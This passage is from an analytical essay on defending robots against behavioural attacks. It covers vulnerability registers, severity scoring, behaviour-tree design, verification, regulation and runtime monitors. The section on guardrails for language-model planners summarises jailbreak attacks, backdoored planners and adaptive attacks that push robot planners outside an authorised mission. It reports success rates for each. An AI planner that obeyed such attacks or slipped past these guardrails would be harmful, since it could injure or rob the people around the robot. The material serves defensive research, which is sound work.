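The CVE rules don't exclude trained models. Numbering authorities must not decide whether to assign a CVE identifier solely by type of technology, such as artificial intelligence or machine learning. A product that someone has altered to contain a backdoor may count as vulnerable, so the rules could cover a robot sold with a task planner like the ones Al Nahian and colleagues corrupted.

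A CVE record has to identify at least one product that is or might be affected by a flaw, but many weaknesses of learned behaviour come from a general method of building products. MITRE's entry on adversarial inputs, CWE-1039, gives assessors a label for cases like the printed fire extinguisher, but the label doesn't show which robots have the problem. In 2020 the vulnerability coordinators at CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University, published a note, VU#425163, about classifiers trained by gradient descent. The note covers an enormous number of systems, because gradient descent is the standard method of fitting a neural network.

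Somebody would therefore have to test each product separately for the weakness, and might not find it. Commercial traffic-sign systems resisted many attacks that had worked on academic models.

A tally of vulnerability records can also badly understate how many ways there are to make robots fail. The rules call for separate numbers when flaws can be fixed independently, and for one number when nobody is sure. Researchers might find a thousand images that each make a robot drop what it is holding. Retraining the robot's policy might fix 700 of these failures and introduce some new ones, and nobody could say in advance which failures share a cause. A numbering authority could therefore reasonably record all thousand as one vulnerability. If the same policy ran on 20 models of robot, there might still be only one record, because products that share the vulnerable code share the number.

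Recent policy changes haven't resolved this. The August 2026 revision clarified how to treat insecure default settings and detection methods, but its list of changes includes nothing about learned behaviour. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* concerns AI companies' role in finding flaws, which they may now discover faster than the existing process can handle.

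The most promising development is VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which offers CVE numbers for flaws in robots and other AI systems that control physical behaviour, and explicitly includes "perception, decision-making, and actuation logic". VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* points out that influencing what a robot sees, hears or believes can be enough to redirect it. In August 2026, the company also released a free simulation tool that lets developers test whether an attack makes their robot depart from its task (VicOne, 2026). But numbering authorities must still follow the general rules on physical attacks, and developers who find a problem in simulation have no obvious reason to publish it.

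### Severity scores

Registers usually attach a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable system, the basic score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

$$6.42\,\big[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big] \;+\; 8.22\,V K P U.$$

The first part measures the damage. $C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 when the loss is high and 0 when there is none. The second part measures how easy the attack is. $V$ is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.2 for a physical one. $K$, $P$ and $U$ reflect the attack's complexity, the privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. For the easiest attacks these three are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85.

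A network attack that is easy in every respect and causes all three losses scores 5.87 + 3.89, which rounds up to 9.8, the published score of the Universal Robots flaw. If an assessor treats the box robbery as an easy physical attack that causes only a complete loss of availability, its basic score is 3.60 + 0.91, which rounds up to 4.6, or "medium", whether the robot was carrying a pizza or heart medication.

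Robot security researchers had noticed this gap by 2018, when IOActive contributed to the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which adds safety, the robot's surroundings and downstream effects on physical systems. Alias Robotics lists robot safety first among the things its scoring system considers. The later CVSS version 4.0 also lets assessors record effects on human safety. Either system could in principle rate the loss of the medication as more serious than the loss of the pizza. But an assessor calculates a score only after somebody has accepted the problem as a vulnerability, so better scoring won't get the box robbery into a register.

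### What a low count can show

The number of records depends heavily on how hard people look and whether they submit what they find. When Alias Robotics introduced an earlier robot vulnerability database in 2019, a robotics developer replied (Joe, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*) that the US national database had few robot entries because "people have not submitted issues". His own team had submitted three that year, all of them memory or number-handling errors in robot software packages. The CVE Program's *Our CVE Story From Robot Security Research to Managing Robot Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that after Alias Robotics gained the authority to issue CVE numbers in February 2020, more than 30 followed for robots and their components, although robots had not suddenly become less secure.

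The same thing is now happening to software in general. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche*, one security firm calculates that the rate of CVE discoveries has risen by more than 130% since 2025, as AI tools have come into use for finding vulnerabilities.

For behavioural weaknesses there is the additional hurdle of acceptance. If $N$ weaknesses exist, and people find a share $f$ of them, submit a share $s$ of those and get a share $a$ of the submissions accepted, then the expected number of records is

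$$R = N f s a.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that people find 10% of behavioural weaknesses, submit 10% of what they find and get 5% of the submissions accepted. If 2,000 weaknesses exist, the register should contain about one on average. If only 20 exist, it should contain about 0.01. If the records are independent rare events, the chance of an empty register is 37% in the first case and 99% in the second. An empty register is therefore less than three times as likely with 20 weaknesses as with 2,000, even though 2,000 is 100 times as many.

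That is very weak evidence that such weaknesses are rare, and no evidence that they are common. The figures reported from the December database don't show how many behavioural weaknesses it contains, because they sort records by access, login, fix and possible harm. Anyone who wanted to learn more could submit some behavioural weaknesses. Wan and colleagues' nine weaknesses in Apollo and Autoware would make a good test, since each belongs to a named product and eight come from rules that the software applies as written. Refusals would be informative too. The CVE Program has to consider changing its rules if a consensus develops around a "Vulnerability-like" issue, and a consensus can't develop about cases that nobody has submitted.

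## Design practices before deployment

Vulnerability registers deal with robots already in use, but Colledanchise thinks prevention is probably the most important countermeasure. He recommends that designers rank protective behaviours above the user's tasks, make the robot's behaviour tolerate failed steps, verify it formally, describe it in a form people can read, and control software updates. He tested none of these practices. Most of the evidence comes from other work on behaviour trees, some of it his own, and is stronger for the first three practices than for readability and updates.

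### Ranking protective behaviours

A behaviour tree represents a robot's behaviour as a tree of conditions and actions that the software rechecks many times a second. Each recheck, or tick, starts at the top. The conditions and actions at the ends of the branches return success, failure or, for an action that isn't finished, running. They are connected by two kinds of node, sequences and selectors, which both work through their branches from left to right. A sequence stops at the first branch that fails or is still running, while a selector stops at the first that succeeds or is still running, so a selector's branches are in order of priority. Nav2, the navigation software that stood in for the robot in the box robbery, uses a behaviour tree.

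Colledanchise's example ranks "stop if overheated" above "recharge if needed", and both above the user's task. As a behaviour tree, it looks like this:

- Selector
  - Sequence: *Overheated?* then *Stop and cool down*
  - Sequence: *Battery low?* then *Go and recharge*
  - *Do the user's task*

Suppose a user sends this robot on one errand after another on a hot day.

| Moment | Overheated? | Battery low? | What the robot does |
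|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out | No | No | The user's task |
| Halfway up a hill | Yes | Yes | Stops and cools down |
| Ten minutes later | No | Yes | Drives to the charger |
| After charging | No | No | The user's task |

On the hill, the first sequence returns running, so the selector never reaches the other two branches. The user can't override this by sending more orders, because orders affect only the third branch.

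If the robot is cool and charged when it meets the thieves with the cardboard boxes, both conditions fail at every tick, so it carries on with the user's task and drives into the alley. The ranking protects it only from dangers that the designers put on the list. The thieves could even benefit from the list. If the detours drain the battery, the robot will abandon its trip home and go to a charger, whose location they may know.

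Colledanchise adds that the robot must be able to interrupt its lower-ranked tasks. However, the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that stopping at once can be dangerous when a robot is bearing a load or in physical contact with someone. For example, a care robot that overheats while lifting a patient should put the patient down before stopping.

He also wants to stop users from changing the protective behaviours, or even seeing them. Preventing changes is sensible, but hiding the rules is weak protection when people can learn them by watching. The activists in San Francisco learned how to stop the cars by seeing just one stalled with a cone on its bonnet.

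A ranking can also fail because of a small detail in how the tree runs. One common kind of sequence remembers which branch is still running, so the next tick returns straight to that branch and skips everything to its left. Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, presents a tree for a survey drone that should land if its battery is critical and fly to a charging station if it is merely low. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, rebuilt this tree as closely as their software allowed and found that the drone doesn't land if its battery becomes critical on the way to the charger. Once the drone sets off, later ticks return to that step and skip the battery check.

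### What the safety proof assumes

Colledanchise and Ögren, in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems* (2014, extended in 2017), proved that ranking a robot's modules can keep it safe under certain conditions. In their example, a drone has two modules in a memoryless sequence. The first keeps the drone above 1,000 feet, and the second carries out the mission but runs only while the first returns success.

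Let $x$ be the state of the system, $O$ the states it must avoid, and $S$ the states in which the protective module reports success. Let $I$ be a set of states from which that module always gets back to $S$ in finite time without entering $O$. Finally, let $f(x)$ be the next state when the mission module is in control. The proof needs two conditions for some distance $d$:

$$\|f(x)-x\| < d \;\text{ for every } x, \qquad \text{and every state within } d \text{ of } S \text{ is in } I.$$

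The first condition limits how far the mission module can move the system in one step. The second ensures that the protective module can recover from wherever that step ends. If both conditions hold and the system starts in $I$, it never enters $O$. While the mission module runs, the state is in $S$. The first step that leaves $S$ covers less than $d$, so it ends in $I$, where the protective module takes over.

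If the mission module can lower the drone by less than 50 feet per step, the protective module has to be able to climb safely from anything above 950 feet. If it can, the drone will stay out of $O$ even if the mission module is badly written, learned from data or malicious. This is a strong argument for putting protection in a separate, higher-ranked module.

The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the module in control. If a downdraught drops the drone 200 feet in one step, the proof no longer applies. When people are nearby, the next state is $f(x,h)$, where $h$ is whatever they do, and the limit $d$ has to hold for everything they might do. That is realistic for a motor's temperature, which a bystander can't change much in a tenth of a second, but less realistic for the distance to the nearest obstacle, because someone can drop a box in front of the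 robot. The proof also assumes that the robot measures its state correctly.

The robot's own position also changes slowly, so designers could use this result against the box thieves by putting the alley in $O$ and adding a higher-ranked module that steers the robot away from it. The thieves could still surround the robot with boxes, which would break the assumption that it always gets back to $S$, but the robot would then be stuck in the street instead of the alley. However, the designers would have to know in advance which places are dangerous, and the robot would sometimes avoid a safe short cut.

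*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren, 2022) reviews ways to combine behaviour trees with control barrier functions for movements that need finer control. Several of the safety filters that Bao and colleagues defeated were based on control barrier functions. *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) describes an underwater vehicle that uses node order, as in the drone example, to check its safety before starting other tasks.

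### Tolerating failed steps

Colledanchise argues that attackers may exploit a robot that can't cope with unexpected conditions or recover from a failed step. In a behaviour tree, a selector can provide this recovery by trying a second method if the first fails.

Colledanchise and Ögren proved that this works if the second method always ends in a state the first can handle. If the first method then needs at most $\tau_1$ seconds and the second at most $\tau_2$, the robot reaches its goal within $\tau_1+\tau_2$ seconds from any state that either method can handle. For example, a car that meets a blocked lane can overtake and then go back to normal driving.

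Thieves who keep moving the boxes defeat this guarantee, because each detour ends at another blockage and the robot never gets back to normal driving. Colledanchise and Ögren also warn that a robot can switch back and forth between two behaviours, a problem they call chattering, which people might provoke deliberately.

Tolerance can also give an attacker more behaviours to exploit. One of the paper's trees, loosely based on an earlier self-driving car, starts with careful driving in its lane. If the car makes no progress, the tree allows overtaking, then reversing, then smaller safety margins, and finally very slow driving off the road. Each step is reasonable when the obstacle is a broken-down lorry. But someone who blocks the car on purpose can make it take each step in turn until it leaves the road. The robot in the robbery has the same problem. Designers therefore need to limit how far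 a robot will go to finish a task, even though it will then give up on some tasks it could have completed.

### Formal verification

Testing tries some of the situations a robot might meet. Model checking, the kind of formal verification used most often on behaviour trees, examines every situation that a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings allows. If a stated property can fail, the model checker returns a sequence of events that makes it fail.

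Model checking suits security well. If the model allows a goal to appear anywhere on a map, the checker tries every position, including the one an attacker would choose, rather than treating the position as random.

The wording of the property matters a great deal. Serbinowska and colleagues give the example of a drone that wanders north, south, east or west at each tick. Two properties sound similar:

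$$\mathrm{AF}\;\text{goal} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{AG\,EF}\;\text{goal}.$$

The first property means that the drone reaches the goal whatever happens. This is false, because the drone could go back and forth forever. The second means that the drone can still reach the goal from wherever it has got to, and this is true. A manufacturer that proved only the second property for a delivery robot would have little protection against someone blocking the robot, because the property would still hold if the robot could deliver once that person left.

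Ingrand's drone shows how a correct proof can miss a flaw. His software built a set of about 49 million reachable states in 76 minutes. He proved, among other things, that a critical battery leads to a landing attempt, and that under one model of timing the attempt comes within two ticks. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the drone's behaviour tree and found that the drone can keep flying with a critical battery. The results are compatible because Ingrand's property applies when the drone has just measured its battery and found it critical, while theirs applies whenever the tree is active and the battery is critical, including the ticks in which the drone skips the measurement. Their tree isn't identical to the original, but they locate the flaw in the tree itself and say that Ingrand's tools could express it.

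Model checking can also cover small learned components. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two neural networks to steer a drone across a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. Each network takes four numbers giving the drone's position and its goal, so there are only $10^4$ possible inputs, and the software stored the network's output for each. Both networks always avoided the obstacles, but only the one with a perfect training score always brought the drone to its goal when the goal square had no obstacle. The other, which got 99.95% of its training examples right, could leave the drone stuck forever. A user entitled to choose the destination could cause this without changing the software.

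The same table would be impossible for a robot that steers by camera, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $256^{150{,}528}$ possible values. The software has other methods for larger inputs, but the experiments don't use them.

Checking a design against the box robbery first requires a threat model, which describes what the thieves can do. If each of 100 squares can hold a box, there are $2^{100}$ arrangements, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. If the thieves can have at most two boxes in place at once, there are 5,051. Model checkers don't always have to examine states one at a time, so checking the larger number may still be feasible, but a clear threat model makes the job much easier. The result would not cover thieves who can have three boxes in place.

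There is less evidence from physical robots. Serbinowska and colleagues report that verified trees have run on real underwater vehicles and quadcopters, but they measured only the models and the checking software. Ingrand ran his drone's tree with random faults in battery level and localisation, and the drone responded by landing. These results suggest that engineers can use a verified tree in a working control system, but they don't show how well it withstands people trying to interfere.

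### Readable behaviour and controlled updates

Colledanchise expects readable descriptions of a robot's behaviour to reduce mistakes by users and manufacturers. He contrasts them with a tangled diagram in which any state can lead to many others. An engineer can often replace one branch of a behaviour tree without rewriting the rest. But Ingrand, who builds tools for behaviour trees, calls claims about their readability and ease of debugging "questionable and somewhat subjective".

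For example, the description of his own drone is about a page long and has a comment beside the command to fly to the charger, yet the battery flaw is still easy to miss. A simple structure may help a checking program more than a person. When Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the tree to keep its memory in shared variables, the number of reachable states fell from about 7.5 million to 95,000, and the time to check the drone's height limit fell from 87 seconds to half a second.

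Readability also conflicts with Colledanchise's advice to hide protective behaviours from users. A reasonable compromise might be to give users a plain account of what the robot will do, such as "I return to the ward if I can't get through", but not the exact thresholds, although attackers could still discover those by experiment.

He suggests that manufacturers may want to limit how often they send updates, because updates also give attackers a way in. Another reason for care is that an update can invalidate a proof. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold after a significant change. In the drone example, a new mission module that flew faster could exceed the limit $d$, so the protective module might fail even though nobody had edited it.

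But slow updates also delay repairs. If a manufacturer releases updates every 90 days, a finished fix waits 45 days on average. It would be better to restrict updates according to what they change. A correction to a password check could go out immediately, while a change to the robot's behaviour would first go through the model checker again. Checking a tree like Ingrand's takes 76 minutes, so this needn't cause much delay. A learned policy would need much longer testing.

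### Threat models for bystanders and users

Threat modelling usually starts from the parts of a system. Karachristou and Clark's *Impact of security on safety*, which gives guidance for robots that work alongside people, places threats in a robot's software and hardware components. An analyst who listed only those would cover the cameras, network ports and motors but miss behavioural vulnerabilities, such as those that can be exploited with a cardboard box.

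When the attacker is a bystander or a permitted user, the analyst also has to list what these people can legitimately change. A bystander can stand somewhere, move an object or put up a sign. A user can choose the task, its timing and perhaps its order in the queue. For each of these actions, the analyst identifies the worst thing the robot would do in response. Checking identities helps little, because bystanders don't need to log in and permitted users have valid logins.

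Safety engineers could analyse behavioural vulnerabilities with an existing method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used to find hazards across the whole system. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* describes STPA and recommends treating human operators as part of the robot's control structure. Bystanders arguably belong there too, since a person who blocks a corridor changes where the robot goes. *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026) combines STPA with descriptions of the people involved, who could include a bored child or a thief, and their motives. In *Towards human centred threat assessment*, May-Chahal, Deville and colleagues argue that threat assessment shouldn't depend only on quantifiable inputs and should also consider lasting patterns of human and organisational behaviour.

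For a hospital delivery robot, one row of such an analysis might look like this.

| Asset | Lever | Harm | Design change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine for a patient on a ward | Anyone can block a corridor and so influence the detour | Someone steals the medicine in an empty corridor, and the patient misses a dose | The robot uses only corridors that staff can see, and waits at a nurses' station if these are blocked | Staff have to finish some deliveries on foot |

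The extra staff time is easier to estimate than the benefit. If, to use invented figures, the robot makes 60 deliveries a day and innocent obstructions block all the permitted corridors on 3% of them, staff would have to complete 1.8 deliveries a day. At four minutes each, that comes to about 44 hours a year. The hospital should make the change if it expects preventing thefts and missed doses to be worth more than those hours, which is probably the case for strong painkillers but is not for clean sheets.

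The change leaves some risk. Someone can still block the corridors to delay a dose, and now knows where the robot will wait. The change also doesn't stop staff who are entitled to redirect the robot from sending it somewhere else. That risk needs a separate row, perhaps with a rule that nobody can redirect a robot while it is carrying controlled drugs. Under that rule, the robot would make a wasted trip whenever a patient changes wards.

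### What standards and laws require

Six standards and laws are particularly relevant. ISO 10218:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO 21448 covers harm that road vehicles can cause without breaking down, and UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety of autonomous vehicles and similar products. The other three are European Union laws: the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act for products with digital elements, and the AI Act. The last two were adopted in 2024. Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of systems the Act classes as high-risk.

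The table shows whether each one covers a robot that someone exploits without compromising its software. "Arguably" marks an interpretation of the wording, not a settled rule.

| Text | Relevant content | Does it reach such a robot? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Foreseeable misuse, and cybersecurity where it affects safety | Arguably in a factory; its scope leaves out robots serving the public |
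| ISO 21448 | Foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate feature abuse | Arguably, when a bystander exploits a weak specification |
| UL 4600 | A reasoned case, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe | Arguably, if hostile bystanders are a credible hazard |
| Machinery Regulation | Control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard | Arguably yes, and this is the closest fit |
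| Cyber Resilience Act | Protection from weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit | Doubtful; its detailed duties mostly concern data, access and updates |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience when unauthorised third parties exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance | Arguably, if the robot's AI is high-risk |

The Machinery Regulation suits behavioural vulnerabilities well because its wording doesn't require the attacker to enter the software. But it deals with injury and damage to health, so it applies more clearly to a stack of boxes that makes a robot hit someone than to one that leads to the theft of a pizza. The theft of heart medication would be somewhere in between.

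Article 15 also mentions inputs designed to make an AI model err, which describes the colourful patches that disrupt vision-language-action models and probably the printed fire extinguisher. The boxes are harder to classify because the robot recognises them correctly, but they change its route, so a regulator could treat them as an attempt to alter its outputs.

Both EU texts refer to third parties, so they may not cover attacks by users. The visitor who adds an errand to a humanoid's schedule, for example, may have permission to do so. Article 15 separately calls for resilience to errors and faults that arise when a system interacts with people, which might cover a collision after two permitted errands. A regulator might not read it that way, so it would be safer for manufacturers to include permitted users in the risk assessment from the start.

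## Monitoring and response while the robot runs

Prevention will miss some attacks, so a robot also needs a way to notice them. Colledanchise recommends runtime monitors, separate programs that watch the running robot and report when it breaks a stated rule. The software works normally during a behavioural attack, so the monitor has to check how the robot's task is going.

### The timer

Colledanchise's timer for the box robbery needs no information about boxes or thieves. It starts when the robot gets a new destination and raises an alarm if the robot hasn't arrived within a limit $T$.

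The hard part is choosing the limit. As an illustration, suppose that normal trips average 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and that their lengths are normally distributed. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of a false alarm on a normal trip is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-10}{2}\right).$$

| Limit | False alarms per 1,000 trips | Delay if thieves take the robot at minute 5 |
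|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 159 | 7 minutes |
| 14 minutes | 23 | 9 minutes |
| 16 minutes | 1.35 | 11 minutes |

Robberies are so rare that even the 16-minute limit produces mostly false alarms. If thieves attack one trip in 100,000 and the timer catches every attack, there are 135 false alarms for each real one. With the 12-minute limit there are about 15,900. The people who answer these alarms will soon assume that the robot has only been delayed.

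A monitor can do better by checking progress during the trip. Let $r_t$ be the share of the route that remains after $t$ minutes. On an average trip it should be $1-t/10$, so the robot is behind by

$$s_t = r_t - \left(1-\frac{t}{10}\right).$$

Suppose the alarm sounds when $s_t$ exceeds 0.6. A normal trip at a steady speed sets it off only if the trip lasts more than 16 minutes, so it gives as many false alarms as the 16-minute timer. But if thieves stop the robot halfway, at minute 5, $r_t$ stays at 0.5 and the alarm sounds just after minute 11. The delay is then about 6 minutes, compared with 11 for the timer.

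Colledanchise also suggests monitoring the quality of the robot's service, since an attack will probably make some measure of it worse. In the box robbery, a natural measure is the number of times a blockage forces a new route during a trip. If normal trips average half a blockage, and blockages are independent, an alarm set to sound at the fourth would go off falsely on about 1.75 trips in 1,000. That is close to the false-alarm rate of the 16-minute timer, but this alarm could sound while the robot is still in a public street. Real blockages cluster around roadworks and market days, so a company would have to set the threshold from its own records.

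### Monitors for behaviour trees

Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, built and ran similar monitors. Their robot had to stop its task and go to the charger when its battery fell below 30%, and the battery was never to fall below 20%. The monitors read the messages passing between the behaviour tree and the rest of the software without changing them.

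A monitor can check the 20% rule at any moment, but it can never establish that the robot has broken a rule to go to the charger "eventually", because the robot might still go. The researchers therefore gave such rules a deadline, so this monitor also needs a timer.

In two simulations, the researchers set the battery to 10% by hand and planted a bug in the battery check, and the monitors reported both violations. In a third demonstration, a person playing a malicious user repeatedly used a joypad to drive a real R1 humanoid away from its charger. The monitor raised the alarm when the battery dropped below 20%.

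The last demonstration comes closest to the box robbery, but the monitor detected the flat battery, not the interference that caused it. The rule about going to the charger wouldn't have detected the interference either, because the robot did set off each time. The user also overrode the navigation commands, which a stranger in the street couldn't do. These demonstrations show that such monitors can run on a real robot, but not how reliably they detect attacks.

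### Learned anomaly detectors

Engineers have to write each rule that a monitor checks by hand, which is difficult when a vision-language-action model may face thousands of different tasks. They can instead train a detector to recognise unusual runs. Colledanchise notes that such detectors work much better when they learn from labelled failures, but few companies are likely to have many recordings of robots under attack.

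Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Progress Probes $P^2$* by training only on successful runs. A vision-language-action model computes many internal values between receiving an image and choosing a movement. The researchers fitted a linear formula that uses those values to estimate how much of the task remains. Their monitor compares the estimate with the progress expected by that time, as in the delivery example, and raises an alarm if the robot is too far behind. It runs 5 to 20,000 times faster than a monitor that relies on a separate large model.

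They tested the detector on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, and on six real manipulation tasks. The introduction reports scores of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on the real tasks. The score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The introduction also claims that the detector matches or beats SAFE, which learns from failed runs too, but the results table gives SAFE up to 0.930 on whole simulated runs. The 0.788 may come from a different comparison.

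If the suspicion scores of failed and successful runs are both normally distributed with the same spread, a score of 0.788 means that a threshold allowing 5% false alarms would catch only about 30% of failures. With a score of 0.930, it would catch about 67%.

Engineers often set the threshold by a method called conformal prediction. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for example, uses the highest suspicion score reached in any of 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and setting off a false alarm. For a robot that does 20 jobs a day, that is about one false alarm a day.

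This guarantee covers only false alarms, so the detector may still miss most attacks. The guarantee also requires new runs to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains. An attack may break that requirement, and so could an ordinary change such as a new carpet. *SAFECAST* (2026) aims to make detectors more reliable under changed conditions by including deliberately altered conditions in their training and calibration.

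*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can have a short detection time and still be useless, for instance if it raises an alarm at the start of every run. To measure the true delay, researchers need to know when each failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels recordings frame by frame, marking when the robot first clearly departed from its task and when it recovered, if it did.

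It also helps to know what has gone wrong, because a robot that has dropped a cup needs a different response from one that is being stolen. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests failure classification on real robots. On tasks that had appeared in training, three versions of the detector identified the kind of failure correctly 54% to 57% of the time. On new tasks they were correct only 13% to 22% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. For now, a learned detector's alarm on an unfamiliar task is mostly a signal that someone should check the robot.

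### Guardrails for language-model planners

When a language model writes a robot's plan, a guardrail can check the plan before the robot carries it out. The Binghamton team paired its backdoored planners with a defence of this kind. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a well-known example. Its designers write general rules, such as not harming anyone and keeping out of hazardous areas. A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, uses the robot's current map to turn these rules into specific restrictions. A logic program then checks the plan against the restrictions and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

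RoboGuard's restrictions change as the robot's map changes. In one test, researchers told a robot to find a person and collide with them. No person was on the map at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a restriction and blocked the collision.

The researchers tried to make the robot carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour. In simulation, the most effective attack on the unguarded planner succeeded 92.3% of the time, and RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. When the attacking program could adapt to the guarded robot, with increasing access to its internal information, it succeeded between 2.5% and 5.2% of the time. On a real Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten safe tasks. With only ten safe tasks, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

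RoboGuard did less well in an independent comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, using five published attack methods. Without a guardrail, the attacks caused the intended hazard 47.7% of the time on average. RoboGuard reduced this to 23.9%, and the best guardrails reduced it to about 20%. The hazards included fires, electric shocks and poisoning, so RoboGuard may have done worse partly because its designers developed it around the dangers of a mobile robot.

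RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the attacks, so its interventions could have prevented a hazard in at most 18%. Yet the hazard rate fell by almost 24 percentage points. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a difference in how the planner behaved when the guardrail was attached, so RoboGuard may be less effective than the drop suggests.

Giving a guardrail more information can make it miss more attacks. EMBGuard missed 33% of attacks when it received only the user's instruction, and 64% when it also received the robot's camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image dilutes the warning signs in the text.

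The guardrails also wrongly blocked between 2.7% and 26.8% of safe instructions when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the planner. RoboGuard made the average task take about 15 times as long, and another guardrail, RoboSafe, about 20 times. That delay might be acceptable for a robot clearing a table, but it would not be for one crossing a road.

The tests differ so much that their headline figures can't be ranked.

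| Test | Robot | Compared with | False alarms | Delay | Could attackers adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colledanchise and colleagues | Simulated robot and R1 humanoid | Nothing | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Simulated and real manipulation tasks | Other monitors | Comparison made at 5% | Measured as a share of the run | No attackers |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Simulated robot and Clearpath Jackal | The same planner, unguarded | None in ten safe tasks on the Jackal | Given in computing use, not seconds | Yes |
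| Wang and colleagues | Simulated household robot | The same planner, unguarded | 2.7% to 26.8% | Up to about 20 times the normal task time | To the planner, not the guardrail |

Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend that tests of runtime defences report the gain in safety, success on ordinary tasks, delay, how often the defence intervenes and how often the robot recovers. The table does not include recovery because most of the tests it covers end with an alarm or a blocked plan.

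*AuthGuard-R* (2026) checks whether the owner authorised an action, which a list of harms can't show. Its gate compares each action with a mission the owner digitally signed. In one experiment, a language model repeatedly revised its attack based on the responses of the robot's planner. The planner went outside the mission in 36 of 60 trials, and the gate blocked all 36. That result is promising for attacks that redirect a robot without breaking any safety rule. The gate would not help in the box robbery, though, because the robot is still on its authorised trip home when it enters the alley. RoboGuard's rule about hazardous areas might help if the map marked the alley as hazardous.

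### Recognising hostility and signalling intent

Anderson and Shumailov proposed in 2021 that robots should notice signs of danger early, as people do when a street feels unsafe before anyone has broken a rule. They argue that detecting an attack on a learned model is usually easier than making the model immune to it, so a robot should treat signs of attack as a warning and operate more cautiously.

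The Taboo Trap detects unusual inputs by monitoring the model's internal values. Engineers choose certain values and train the model to avoid producing them on normal inputs. If one appears later, the input is probably unlike anything in the training data, and enough of these signals raise an alarm. Different robots can have different forbidden values, so an attack developed on one may not work on another. The method is meant for deliberately altered inputs such as doctored images, so an ordinary cardboard box probably wouldn't trigger it.

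Detecting hostile people is harder. Anderson and Shumailov report that laboratory systems can infer emotions from faces and body movements at close range, but say that doing so at a distance raises technical and ethical problems. They suggest it might be simpler to agree on a hand sign for telling a drone to go away.

They also want robots to make their own intentions clear. A food-delivery robot near the Berkeley campus once sped up and kept bumping into Shumailov, with a smiling face on its screen, until he stepped off the pavement. A robot that can apologise or show that it is about to back away may provoke fewer people, though a signal that reassures a nervous pedestrian may not deter a thief.

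No published study seems to have tested the whole proposal. One part has been tested with the Osaka robot, which estimated the risk of abuse and moved away from groups of children in response. For signalling, the closest evidence is a side observation in *Too good to be true* (2024), a field experiment on how people react to free gifts from robots. Twenty-one people stole cookies from a small humanoid called Nao, and nine touched it uninvited. The robot told them not to touch it or not to take cookies without permission. Two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters stepped in. The study didn't compare this with a robot that stayed silent, so it can't show whether the warnings helped, but it does suggest that people can find a warning without consequences entertaining.

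### When stopping is unsafe

Colledanchise calls it naive to respond to an alarm by switching off the motors, because a car on a motorway or a drone above a crowd may be more dangerous without power. Stopping the robot in the alley would only make the theft easier.

Stopping a car safely is also difficult. According to Anderson and Shumailov, some countries require a driverless car to have a separate safety system that slows it to a halt in its lane if it gets confused. But cars often get confused at roadworks because they can't tell which lane they are in.

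Even where stopping is safe, false alarms can make it a bad default. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $L$ the loss that stopping would prevent in a real attack, and $c$ the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile on average only if

$$pL > (1-p)\,c.$$

In the timer example with the 16-minute limit, there were 135 false alarms for each real one, so the response makes sense only if $L$ is more than 135 times $c$. That may be true of a robot carrying strong painkillers, but surely not of one carrying a pizza. A response with a smaller $c$, such as sending an operator the robot's position and a camera picture, makes sense at a much lower $p$. A designer can therefore have the robot start with harmless responses that have a small $c$, and keep the drastic ones for alarms that a second signal confirms.

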